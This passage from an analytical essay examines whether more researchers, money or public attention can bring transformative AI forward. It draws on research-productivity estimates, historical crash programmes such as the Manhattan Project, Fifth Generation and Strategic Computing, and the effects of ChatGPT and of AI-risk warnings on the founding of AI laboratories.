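The choice of wage could exaggerate the fall in research productivity. As more people go to college, the average graduate may be less talented, so the graduate wage may rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of fixed ability. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with wages rising one percentage point a year faster. Research productivity in chips then fell by 5.8 per cent a year, or about twelve-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is a smaller but still large decline.

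#### Crops and medicine

For crops, they compared the growth of American yields per acre with spending on research into each crop. They smoothed the yields because drought or insects can ruin a harvest even when farming knowledge hasn't declined. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research spending on most of them rose much faster.

The table gives some of the results with the faster-rising wage. Bloom and colleagues calculated β by treating λ as 1. The last column, which follows from their β, shows how many times its original number of researchers a field needs to keep up its growth rate after the technology has doubled.

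| | Years | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Researchers needed after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 84 times |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 | 14 times |
| Wheat, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −2.3% | 2.6 | 6.1 times |
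| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 | 0.3 times |

Chips have by far the lowest positive β in the table, although they are the usual example of ideas getting harder to find. Their research productivity fell a long way because the technology went through more than twenty doublings, each of which made the next only slightly harder. In corn, a single doubling of yields takes decades, and research gets far harder along the way. Judging whether another field resembles chips therefore requires knowing how much the technology improved as well as how many people it took. For three areas of AI research, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9, compared with about 5 for chips and 0.4 for the whole economy in this table.

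Cotton is an exception on the broader measure of research, where its research productivity rose. On the narrower measure it fell by 2.4 per cent a year. Whether productivity rose or fell can therefore depend on which research you think contributed to the yields.

One measure of medical research output is the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year. This number showed little trend for decades while research effort rose about nine-fold. Research productivity was down by a factor of 11 in 2007, then partly recovered, and was down by a factor of 5 in 2014. Bloom and colleagues admit that a count of drugs is crude because it gives a minor drug the same weight as an important one, so they rely more on data about particular diseases. For cancer, breast cancer and heart disease, they compared falls in death rates with the number of scientific publications on the disease.

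#### Did the extra researchers make a difference?

If the equation is right, chips would have improved much less without the extra researchers, even though research productivity fell eighteen-fold. This estimate assumes that λ is 1 and that density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, a rise of about three million-fold, while the number of researchers rose eighteen-fold. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have risen only about 1,100-fold by 2014, a gain it had actually passed by 1991. The smaller workforce would have needed well over a century to produce the chips of 2014, so the extra researchers would have brought them forward by much more than the 23 years between 1991 and 2014.

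That calculation depends on λ, which can't be determined from the chip data. The growth rate held steady while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, so L^λ and A^β rose by the same factor. This fixes the ratio of λ to β but not the value of either. If λ were 0.5, β would be about 0.1 instead of 0.2, and by 2014 a workforce that stayed at its 1971 size would have reached the chip density actually achieved in 1997 or 1998. In the extreme case, λ and β would both be 0, and chips would have improved just as fast without the extra researchers.

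Nobody seems to believe the extreme case. Chip companies kept paying for the engineers, and it would be odd if they could have sacked 17 out of every 18 without missing a generation of chips. But duplication could still explain part of the fall in research productivity, which would leave less of it due to harder ideas. This matters to someone who wants to hasten a field now, because duplication reduces what new recruits can add. Harder ideas lengthen the wait but, as the worked example showed, don't change the proportion of it that recruits can save.

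In *Summary*, an outline of a paper by David Thorstad, Harris reports that Thorstad uses the eighteen-fold fall as evidence against a singularity in the futurist sense. Thorstad is right that Moore's law was not the product of constant effort. But the low β for chips means that doubling A takes only slightly more effort, which an intelligence explosion might supply.

#### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

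Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used detailed US Census Bureau records in *The Rising Returns to R&D* and concluded that ideas are not getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues had found the opposite among firms in Compustat, a database of company accounts. Even with the faster-rising wage, research productivity in those firms fell by 3.4 per cent a year when they measured output by sales per employee, and by 13.5 per cent when they measured it by employment.

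The disagreement is partly about what research is supposed to produce. A firm can earn a high return on a new product that mostly takes customers from another firm's slightly older product. If much research is like this, firms' returns could rise without the economy growing any faster. Similarly, an AI laboratory that matches a rival's model may have spent its money well without advancing the state of the art. The date at which a field reaches a scientific target depends on those advances, so chip density and crop yields are more relevant than company accounts.

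### Does adding people ever slow things down?

More researchers still help when λ is below 1, but software engineers have long suspected that extra people can slow a project down. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim engineers call Brooks's law.

Brooks had several reasons for thinking so. Newcomers have to learn the project, usually from the people who would otherwise be finishing it. Someone has to divide the work again. Some tasks can't start until others are done, so extra people would just have to wait. There are also more people to keep informed. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 20 has 190.

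Suppose each person spends 1 per cent of their time talking to each colleague. Ten people then do the work of 9.1 undisturbed people, 20 do the work of 16.2, and 50 do the work of 25.5. Beyond about 50, each extra person reduces the total, and a team of 100 does only as much as one person working alone.

Real organisations avoid this by splitting into smaller teams, so most people never need to speak to each other. Brooks's law also applies to a single project near its deadline. A scientific field can put newcomers on new problems, and over 20 years the time they spend learning the job matters less. So the law isn't good evidence that a whole field has a negative λ. It is a better reason to doubt that a laboratory could finish a project sooner by hiring a thousand people in its final months.

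#### Large teams and large fields

How researchers organise themselves also seems to affect what they find. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the work it built on. Small teams' work tended to be more disruptive, while large teams more often developed ideas that were already popular.

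This suggests that λ could depend on how the newcomers work. If they all joined existing large teams, they might speed up the development of known methods but do little to find any new idea the field was missing. But the study compares teams that chose their own size and problems. Some problems need a large team, so splitting one up wouldn't necessarily make its members more original.

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans found signs of crowding in whole fields. When a field publishes a very large number of papers each year, citations go increasingly to papers that are already famous, and a new paper has less chance of joining them. One explanation is that readers can't keep up, so they rely on well-known work. If so, λ would fall as the field grew, even without duplicated work, because good ideas would go unread. But citations are a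 poor measure of progress. An engineer can use a result without citing it, and researchers in a mature field might cite its classics because those are still the best work available.

#### Sudden inflows of scientists

It is hard to estimate λ from a field's ordinary growth, because people tend to enter a field when it looks promising. The field might then progress quickly even if the new researchers contributed little. Political upheavals come closer to an experiment, since they can move scientists for reasons unrelated to the state of their subject.

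After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians whose specialities overlapped with the newcomers' to those whose specialities didn't. Americans in the overlapping specialities became less productive, and some moved to lesser universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had greatly increased.

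The number of university posts didn't rise much when the Soviet mathematicians arrived, so they partly displaced Americans from research instead of adding to them. The number of working mathematicians, which is what L measures, therefore rose by less than the number of immigrants. Although the case seems to show a λ close to zero, it is better evidence that talented people are of limited use without jobs to go to.

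The Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany had a different effect. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared the research fields of the émigrés with those of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from inventors new to those fields; the Americans already working there didn't become much more productive.

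Neither episode gives a usable number for λ. The émigré chemists were an exceptional group and brought knowledge that American chemists lacked, so doubling a field with ordinary recruits might do less. But their case also suggests that a few newcomers can attract other researchers to a field, possibly many more than first arrived. The worked example leaves this effect out because it treats the size of the field as given.

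## Could a deliberate, well-funded effort bring transformative AI forward?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to found the study of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities), argued in 2010 that a "positive singularity" could come within ten years if people tried hard enough. He meant a singularity in the futurist sense that turns out well for humanity. Effort could therefore bring it about 25 years earlier than Kurzweil's date of 2045, on Goertzel's view. The same question of whether effort could speed up progress arises for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

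### Goertzel's plan

Goertzel's design, CogPrime, combined several kinds of AI, such as logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, in one system. He had been refining it since about 1996, and he estimated that perhaps 40 per cent of it existed as software in OpenCog, an open-source project. To build the rest, he wanted 33 people for five years. At about $130,000 each, plus hardware and an office, this came to $5 million a year, or $25 million in all. The result would be an "AGI toddler", which his team could then teach and develop further.

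Goertzel's estimate amounts to 165 person-years of work, about as much as a laboratory with 2,000 staff does in a month. If he was right, the world was very close to human-level AI in 2010, and no one who could have provided the $25 million recognized it.

Goertzel's argument therefore depends on a workable design that lacks only money and staff, as well as on the claim that money speeds up research. He admitted that several research problems remained, each about the size of a doctoral thesis, but he expected his team to solve them. He thought that each part of the design was very likely to work, and that if the parts worked, the whole should too. Both steps are doubtful. If a design has ten independent parts and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten will work is about 35 per cent. Even if they all work separately, they may not produce a mind when combined.

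Even a small chance of success might have justified the cost. A backer who gave the plan a 1 per cent chance would in effect have been paying $2.5 billion for an AGI toddler, which is little compared with what AI companies now spend. But other people had their own AGI designs, and the backer would have had no good way to choose between them.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) call this kind of claim a "plan", a prediction that a particular scheme will succeed if somebody carries it out. Plans are hard to refute because their proponents can always reply that nobody carried them out.

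Goertzel later raised more than he had asked for. In December 2017 his company SingularityNET sold $36 million of digital tokens in under a minute, according to FinSMEs (2017). In *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel welcomed this as "significant funding behind my AGI visions". VentureBeat's *SingularityNET talks collaborative AI as its token sale hits 400 oversubscription* (2017) described the project as built on OpenCog, so the money had some connection with his design. However, the project's main purpose was to create a marketplace where developers could buy and sell AI services, so it is only a partial test.

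In 2020, when the ten years were up, Goertzel still saw lack of funding as a main obstacle, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020). He then expected human-level AGI in five to twenty years, and thought the rich laboratories were wasting their money on "intellectual dead ends". He has since changed his forecast to 2029, according to the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. The laboratories he dismissed have built systems far more capable than anything based on OpenCog.

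### What other AGI researchers expected

Goertzel had already asked his colleagues how much difference money would make. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on AGI in Washington DC in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked for research organisations or technology companies. All but four were actively doing AI research.

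The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. It also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the participants' median dates for the Turing test as 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent. The extra funding moved their predictions by only a few years, though a typing error meant that the question sometimes said $1 billion, so they weren't all imagining the same sum. If a hundred times as much effort shortened a 31-year wait by three years, λ, the measure of how useful parallel work is, would be only about 0.02, meaning that nearly all the extra work would be wasted.

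*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that many participants in its survey thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people. Some expected massive funding to slow progress, because scholars would turn to administration and making money. One pointed out that researchers build their tools out of earlier tools, which takes time even in a crash programme. Several wanted modest grants for groups with different approaches, and there was particular scepticism about concentrating money in a few approaches. These views don't contradict Goertzel's own request, which was for 20,000 times less per year than the massive funding they were discussing.

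Goertzel and colleagues thought that these doubts were probably sincere, since the participants would have been among the first to benefit from the money. But the participants could still have been wrong, and researchers outside the mainstream of AI may have expected the $100 billion to go to somebody else's approach. AI Impacts adds that people at such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about dates. There is also little reason to trust expert dates in this field. When Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of AI, they couldn't distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Estimating the effect of money is harder still, because it requires predicting one date with the extra money and another without it, and only one of those predictions can ever be checked.

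### How does $100 billion compare with spending now?

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital investment at about $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at about $725 billion. Most of this pays for data centres and their chips. It is not research spending. Much of the equipment runs finished AI systems or ordinary cloud services for customers, and some of Amazon's investment pays for warehouses.

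The research figure is much lower. Reuters reported in October 2025, citing The Information, that OpenAI had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. Seven or eight companies spending at that rate would together spend $100 billion a year, and about eleven would spend the equivalent of $100 billion in 2009 dollars. Research spending has probably grown since then, but few companies publish comparable figures. In 2025 the whole field was probably at or somewhat below the level that the survey described, while data-centre investment was several times that level.

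One of the milestones has arguably been reached since then. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and with an AI system, then say which was human. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a persona. This happened 15 years before the survey participants' median date. The comparison is imperfect because the survey's organisers had encouraged people to think of a one-hour test, and nobody knows when a field with less money would have achieved this. But the result is some evidence against the view that money makes almost no difference, because GPT-4.5 was extremely expensive to train.

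The survey's participants were partly right about breakthroughs, though. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network that easily beat its rivals, on two graphics cards made for video games. Very large budgets became useful once researchers had found methods that kept improving with more compute. The participants had mostly discussed spending money on people and projects, and they may have underestimated how much could be achieved by spending it on chips.

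### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a crash programme. The US Army took charge in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, after the government had spent nearly $2 billion. Physicists already knew a good deal about how to build a bomb when the project began. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. They underestimated the amount, but were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb.

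More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent went on the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs. The project could afford to try several ways of producing these materials at once.

Suppose three independent methods each take two years to try and have an even chance of working. A project that tries all three at once has an 87.5 per cent chance of success within two years. A project that can afford only one method at a time needs six years to reach the same chance. More money directly shortens the search in this case, but only once somebody has identified the methods to try.

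Apollo needed even less new science. When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, engineers understood the laws of motion, had working rockets and could calculate how much thrust they needed. NASA chose how to get there in 1962 and landed in July 1969, at a cost of about $25 billion. Managers could judge progress fairly easily, and see where more money would help, by checking whether a rocket engine produced the required thrust, whereas managers who want human-level AI have no comparable figure to aim for.

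### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, a ten-year effort to build machines with many processors that would reason by logical inference. The ministry hoped that these machines would hold conversations, translate languages and give expert advice. The project's engineers built the machines, some with hundreds of processors. But Andrew Pollack (1992), in the New York Times article *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals after spending more than $400 million, and that the ministry was offering to give the software away.

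The project was committed to logic programming from the start, and faster inference didn't give computers common sense or a grasp of ordinary language. Commercial chips also improved so quickly that there was little reason to buy specialised machines. Several AGI-09 participants cited well-funded, single-paradigm projects like this as a warning.

The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The plan depended on chips, computer design and AI software all advancing in time to support one another. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road at about walking pace, but computer vision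 was far too poor for a battlefield. The initiative ended without producing the general machine intelligence it had sought.

Some of the work was useful. The initiative helped to develop parallel computing, and DARPA also supported Carnegie Mellon University's work on a robot van, which a small neural network called ALVINN learned to steer in the late 1980s. Neural networks are the basis of modern AI, so DARPA was funding early research on the approach that eventually succeeded, although nobody could be sure then that it would.

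A bigger budget would probably not have saved the initiative. A Cray-2, one of the fastest computers of 1985, cost roughly $15 million and performed at most 1.9 billion arithmetic operations a second. The whole $1 billion would have bought 67 of them. Training GPT-2 required about 2 × 10²¹ operations, which would have taken those machines about 500 years.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the methods of 2026 need about 700 times less compute to match GPT-2. With those methods, the same machines could in theory have finished in under nine months, ignoring their small memories and the shortage of digital text in 1985. So DARPA lacked knowledge as much as hardware. But researchers found the better methods by running huge numbers of experiments on later computers, which no budget could have bought at the time.

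### The cuts after the Lighthill report

If money brings AI forward, taking it away should delay AI. The best-known cut followed a report by the applied mathematician James Lighthill, which Britain's Science Research Council published in 1973. Lighthill thought AI had disappointed, especially in attempts to build general-purpose robots. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows far too quickly as problems get larger. The council reduced its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities. American funding also fell in the 1970s, partly because Congress had told the Defense Department to concentrate on research with a direct military use.

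The cuts show that a funder can shrink a national field quickly. Their effect on the date of transformative AI is much harder to judge. Funders withdrew the money because progress had been slow, and the same causes could explain the slow progress afterwards. Researchers in other countries also carried on. And if the methods of the time were running into the combinatorial explosion, a few more years of work on them might have achieved little.

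But a small field may also miss unfashionable ideas. When the report came out, Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student in Edinburgh working on neural networks, which most AI researchers had given up on. He later found work in the United States and then Canada, and was one of AlexNet's three creators. If the cuts had driven him out of research, that might have delayed AI more than losing all the robot research Lighthill criticized. We can't tell how many other students the cuts did drive out.

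### Accelerators and speed bumps

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) listed "accelerators" that could make AI arrive earlier than a simple projection would suggest, and "speed bumps" that could make it arrive later. They didn't estimate the size of each effect or ask which ones a funder could control, but the history of large programmes suggests some rough answers to the second question.

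| | Could a funder change it? |
|---|---|
| **Accelerators** | |
| More hardware | Yes, as fast as factories can supply it |
| Better algorithms | Partly; money buys researchers and experiments, but not a particular discovery |
| Massive datasets | Largely |
| Progress in psychology and neuroscience | Slowly |
| Accelerated science, from more scientists and better tools | Slowly, because people take years to train |
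| Economic incentive to replace human workers | A little; it grows mainly as AI becomes more useful |
| Incentive to be first | Yes, perhaps by accident |
| **Speed bumps** | |
| An end to Moore's law | Partly, by paying for other kinds of chip |
| Depletion of easy discoveries | No, although more effort can make up for it |
| Collapse of society | Hardly |
| Disinclination to build AI | Yes, in either direction |

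The two incentives differ from the other accelerators because they work by changing how much others spend. A government that announces a large AI programme may frighten its rivals into starting their own, as Japan's project did in the 1980s. Total spending could then rise by much more than the government's own contribution, or by less if companies decide to leave the work to the government.

### Would an AI Manhattan Project work now?

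In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Such a program would start with a better idea of how to proceed than DARPA had in 1983. Developers know that larger training runs and better data improve their systems, and they can predict some of the gains in advance. They don't know whether these methods will be enough to produce AI that can take over research. If an essential idea is missing, the program could fall short of its goal, as the Fifth Generation project did.

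A well-funded effort would also need to buy more researchers and chips quickly. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a large part of extra American research spending went into higher pay for researchers, because their numbers couldn't rise quickly. He calculated that estimates ignoring this overstated the effect of the spending by 30 to 50 per cent. Similarly, when chip factories are already working at full capacity, a government that buys more chips may leave fewer for companies.

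In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated how much compute a national project could put into a training run. It assumed that the United States would spend the same share of its economy on the project as it did on Apollo at its peak, or about $244 billion a year. The project could then do a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend. Transformative AI would not necessarily come two years sooner, because larger training runs can't replace every other kind of research.

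The four companies' planned investment for 2026 is about three times the sum that Epoch assumed. A government project could still pool chips now divided among rival laboratories, but much of its spending would pay for things that companies were going to buy anyway. That was not true of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, because no company was about to build an atomic bomb or land people on the Moon. In 2010 an extra $25 million would have been a large addition to AGI research, but nobody knew which design to spend it on. Companies now have a much better idea of what to buy, but they spend so much that another $25 million would make almost no difference.

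## Does public attention speed AI up or slow it down?

Public attention can bring a field far more money and people than any single funder can, without anyone having to plan it. In 2010 Goertzel wanted $25 million for one design, while a product that impresses the public can draw billions into AI as a whole. Attention can also lead to alarm, and people may then demand limits. Both effects have occurred since 2022, but it is hard to tell how large each was and how much would have happened anyway.

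### Four routes from attention to speed

Attention has no direct effect on AI. Somebody has to respond to it by investing, changing jobs, competing harder or restricting the technology.

| Route | What attention might do | What we would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Persuade people to put money into AI, or scare them off | Spending leaves its earlier trend, and buys more research or chips rather than just raising their price |
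| Talent | Draw people into AI research, or out of it into safety work | The number of people advancing AI leaves its earlier trend |
| Rivalry | Make firms or governments hurry for fear of falling behind | Records or statements showing that leaders changed their plans because of a rival |
| Political restraint | Push governments or firms to limit AI | A rule or pause that changes what laboratories do, as well as what they announce |

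Even a clear result in one row would show only part of the effect on dates, because doubling the number of researchers, for example, probably wouldn't double the speed of progress. Progress in AI also attracts attention, so the two would rise together even if attention had no effect. The best evidence is therefore a burst of attention that the state of research didn't make inevitable, or a first-hand account of why somebody acted.

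AI companies admit that rivalry affects them. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back a model may lose customers, investors and its best researchers to competitors. So no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

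Attention that speeds up the leading American AI developers probably speeds up their Chinese rivals too, because the rivals imitate them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, described a similar problem with weapons. If a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations faster may not increase its lead, and both sides would get more destructive weapons sooner.

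### Did warnings about superintelligence hasten it?

Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, but he started out wanting to reach the singularity as soon as possible. In 2000 he wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for doing so, and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a self-improving AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he realized how dangerous his 1997 AI designs would have been if they had worked. He spent the following years warning people about AI, and in March 2023 he called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large training runs.

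Some people think Yudkowsky's warnings sped AI up instead of slowing it down. In a February 2023 tweet, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people at OpenAI interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

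#### DeepMind's first money

The Singularity Institute launched the Singularity Summit, a public conference, in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the London AI company DeepMind, spoke there in 2010. According to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021), Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house, and Thiel later provided £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million in funding.

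The introduction and the investment are documented, but the claim that DeepMind would have started later without them is only an inference. It is plausible because ordinary investors had little interest in a company with no product and a plan to build AGI. Still, Hassabis was already a successful games designer and neuroscientist, and might have found another backer within a year or two.

Legg hadn't needed Yudkowsky to interest him in AGI. He had worked for one of Goertzel's companies around 2000, and he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed his expectations about AGI after reading Kurzweil. This weakens the claim about Yudkowsky but supports the broader claim that books and conferences about the singularity helped recruit the people who tried to build AGI.

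#### The founding of OpenAI

The evidence about OpenAI's founders is more direct. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman praised the same book on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". They announced OpenAI in December.

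A first-hand document shows a founder moving from fear of AI to a plan for building it. It also shows how the prediction that "somebody will build it anyway" can influence when AI is built. A person who believes it has less reason to stay out of the field, and if enough people reason this way, AI arrives sooner than it otherwise would.

#### Would others have built it anyway?

There is a strong case that others would have done so. These warnings played no part in the development of AlexNet, and Google hired its creators in 2013. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. If DeepMind and OpenAI had never existed, many of their staff would probably have worked on AI at Google, Facebook or a university.

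But this reply doesn't settle when the discovery would have been made. OpenAI bet on very large language models earlier and more heavily than most of its rivals, and trained GPT-3 in 2020. Without OpenAI, the same discovery might have come a few months or several years later, and we can't determine which from Altman's tweet. He is a good source on his own motives and a weaker one on DeepMind's funding, but he is no better placed than anyone else to know what would have happened otherwise.

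He also had a reason to present acceleration as good news. In a follow-up tweet he suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, because the safest combination was probably an early start and a slow takeoff. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) gives one argument for this combination: an earlier AGI would have fewer spare chips to run on, which might slow the takeoff. The argument works only if the early start doesn't cause people to build many more chips.

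### Attention hazards

Warnings can create what Bostrom calls an "attention hazard", a risk that comes from drawing attention to a powerful idea, even if the idea is already public. In his example, a would-be biological attacker has countless ways of doing harm and doesn't know which would work best. If experts on defence against such attacks talk mostly about viruses, the attacker learns to focus on them.

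A speaker can create an attention hazard without revealing anything new. Good's argument had been in print for 45 years when DeepMind started. The warnings made it more prominent and gave people a reason to think that a small group might do something of enormous importance. Most people hear "The first superintelligence could control the future" as a warning, but an ambitious founder might hear it as an opportunity. Such a founder may mean well, unlike Bostrom's attacker.

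Keeping quiet isn't an easy solution, because clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can convince people that it is valuable. Bostrom also describes the opposite hazard, in which serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks because working on it could damage their reputations. Talk of the singularity had that image for years, so it may have kept some able researchers away from AGI while attracting others, though nobody has counted either group.

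The risk of speeding up AGI by warning about it was probably greatest when few people were thinking about it. In 2010 a single introduction could lead to a new laboratory. Now that governments and the largest companies follow AI closely, another warning is unlikely to alert rich investors to a possibility they had missed.

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Altman's announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called it "an early demo". Willison also recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release it. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months. Because OpenAI might not have released it, the release is the closest thing to an experiment on how sudden public attention affects AI.

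#### Money

Private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, about nine times the level of 2022, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics. But private investment in AI as a whole fell from $103.4 billion to $96 billion, so investors that year moved money within AI more than they added to it. The 2025 edition shows total private investment in AI rising by 44.5 per cent in 2024.

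Some of the investment in generative AI was under discussion before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion, but newspapers had reported talks between the two companies in October 2022.

The break is clearer in chip purchases. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose 61 per cent year on year in the quarter to July 2022 and 171 per cent in the quarter to July 2023, when they reached $10.3 billion. Higher prices may explain part of the rise, but such a jump within eight months of ChatGPT's release is good evidence that ChatGPT and the rush to compete with it brought purchases of computing power forward.

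Adoption by businesses also picked up. In the AI Index's survey data, 55 per cent of organisations used AI in 2023, roughly the same share as since 2019, and 78 per cent did in 2024. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites the latest AI Index's figure of 88 per cent for 2025. Wider use gives developers revenue and investors a reason to expect more, though it doesn't advance AI by itself.

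#### People

Nobody publishes a reliable count of the world's AI researchers. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, give a rough idea of how the field has grown.

| | Papers submitted, first and last year | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | 3,240 to 9,467 | 43% |
| 2020 to 2022 | 9,467 to 10,411 | 5% |
| 2022 to 2025 | 10,411 to 21,575 | 27% |

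Growth picked up after ChatGPT's release, but whether ChatGPT appears to have increased submissions depends on the baseline. The 2025 total was 80 per cent higher than the roughly 12,000 expected if growth had continued at its 2020–2022 rate, but 29 per cent lower than the roughly 30,400 expected if growth had returned to its 2017–2020 rate. The pandemic may have held submissions down between 2020 and 2022, and by 2025 researchers could use AI to write papers faster.

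Even if we take the most favourable baseline and assume that the number of researchers grew as much as the number of papers, 80 per cent more researchers would make progress only about 34 per cent faster with λ at 0.5. Job advertisements don't suggest a sudden rush into AI either. The AI Index found that the share of American advertisements asking for AI skills fell from 2.0 per cent in 2022 to 1.6 per cent in 2023. But individual laboratories did grow quickly. OpenAI went from about 375 employees in January 2023 to about 770 that November.

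#### Rivals

The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and released it only once the gap between Claude and other public systems was smaller. A rival's release thus removed one of Anthropic's reasons for not releasing Claude.

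These cases show companies releasing products sooner, not reaching new capabilities sooner. Claude already existed, and OpenAI had finished training the much stronger GPT-4 in August 2022. Any effect on capabilities would have to appear in later systems, built after the new money had bought chips and experiments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives some support to that link. He credits the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). But developers had been rapidly increasing the compute in their largest training runs for more than a decade before ChatGPT. How much ChatGPT sped up the arrival of the 2026 systems is still a matter of inference.

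### Attention that aims to slow AI down

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a charity concerned with large-scale risks called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Musk.

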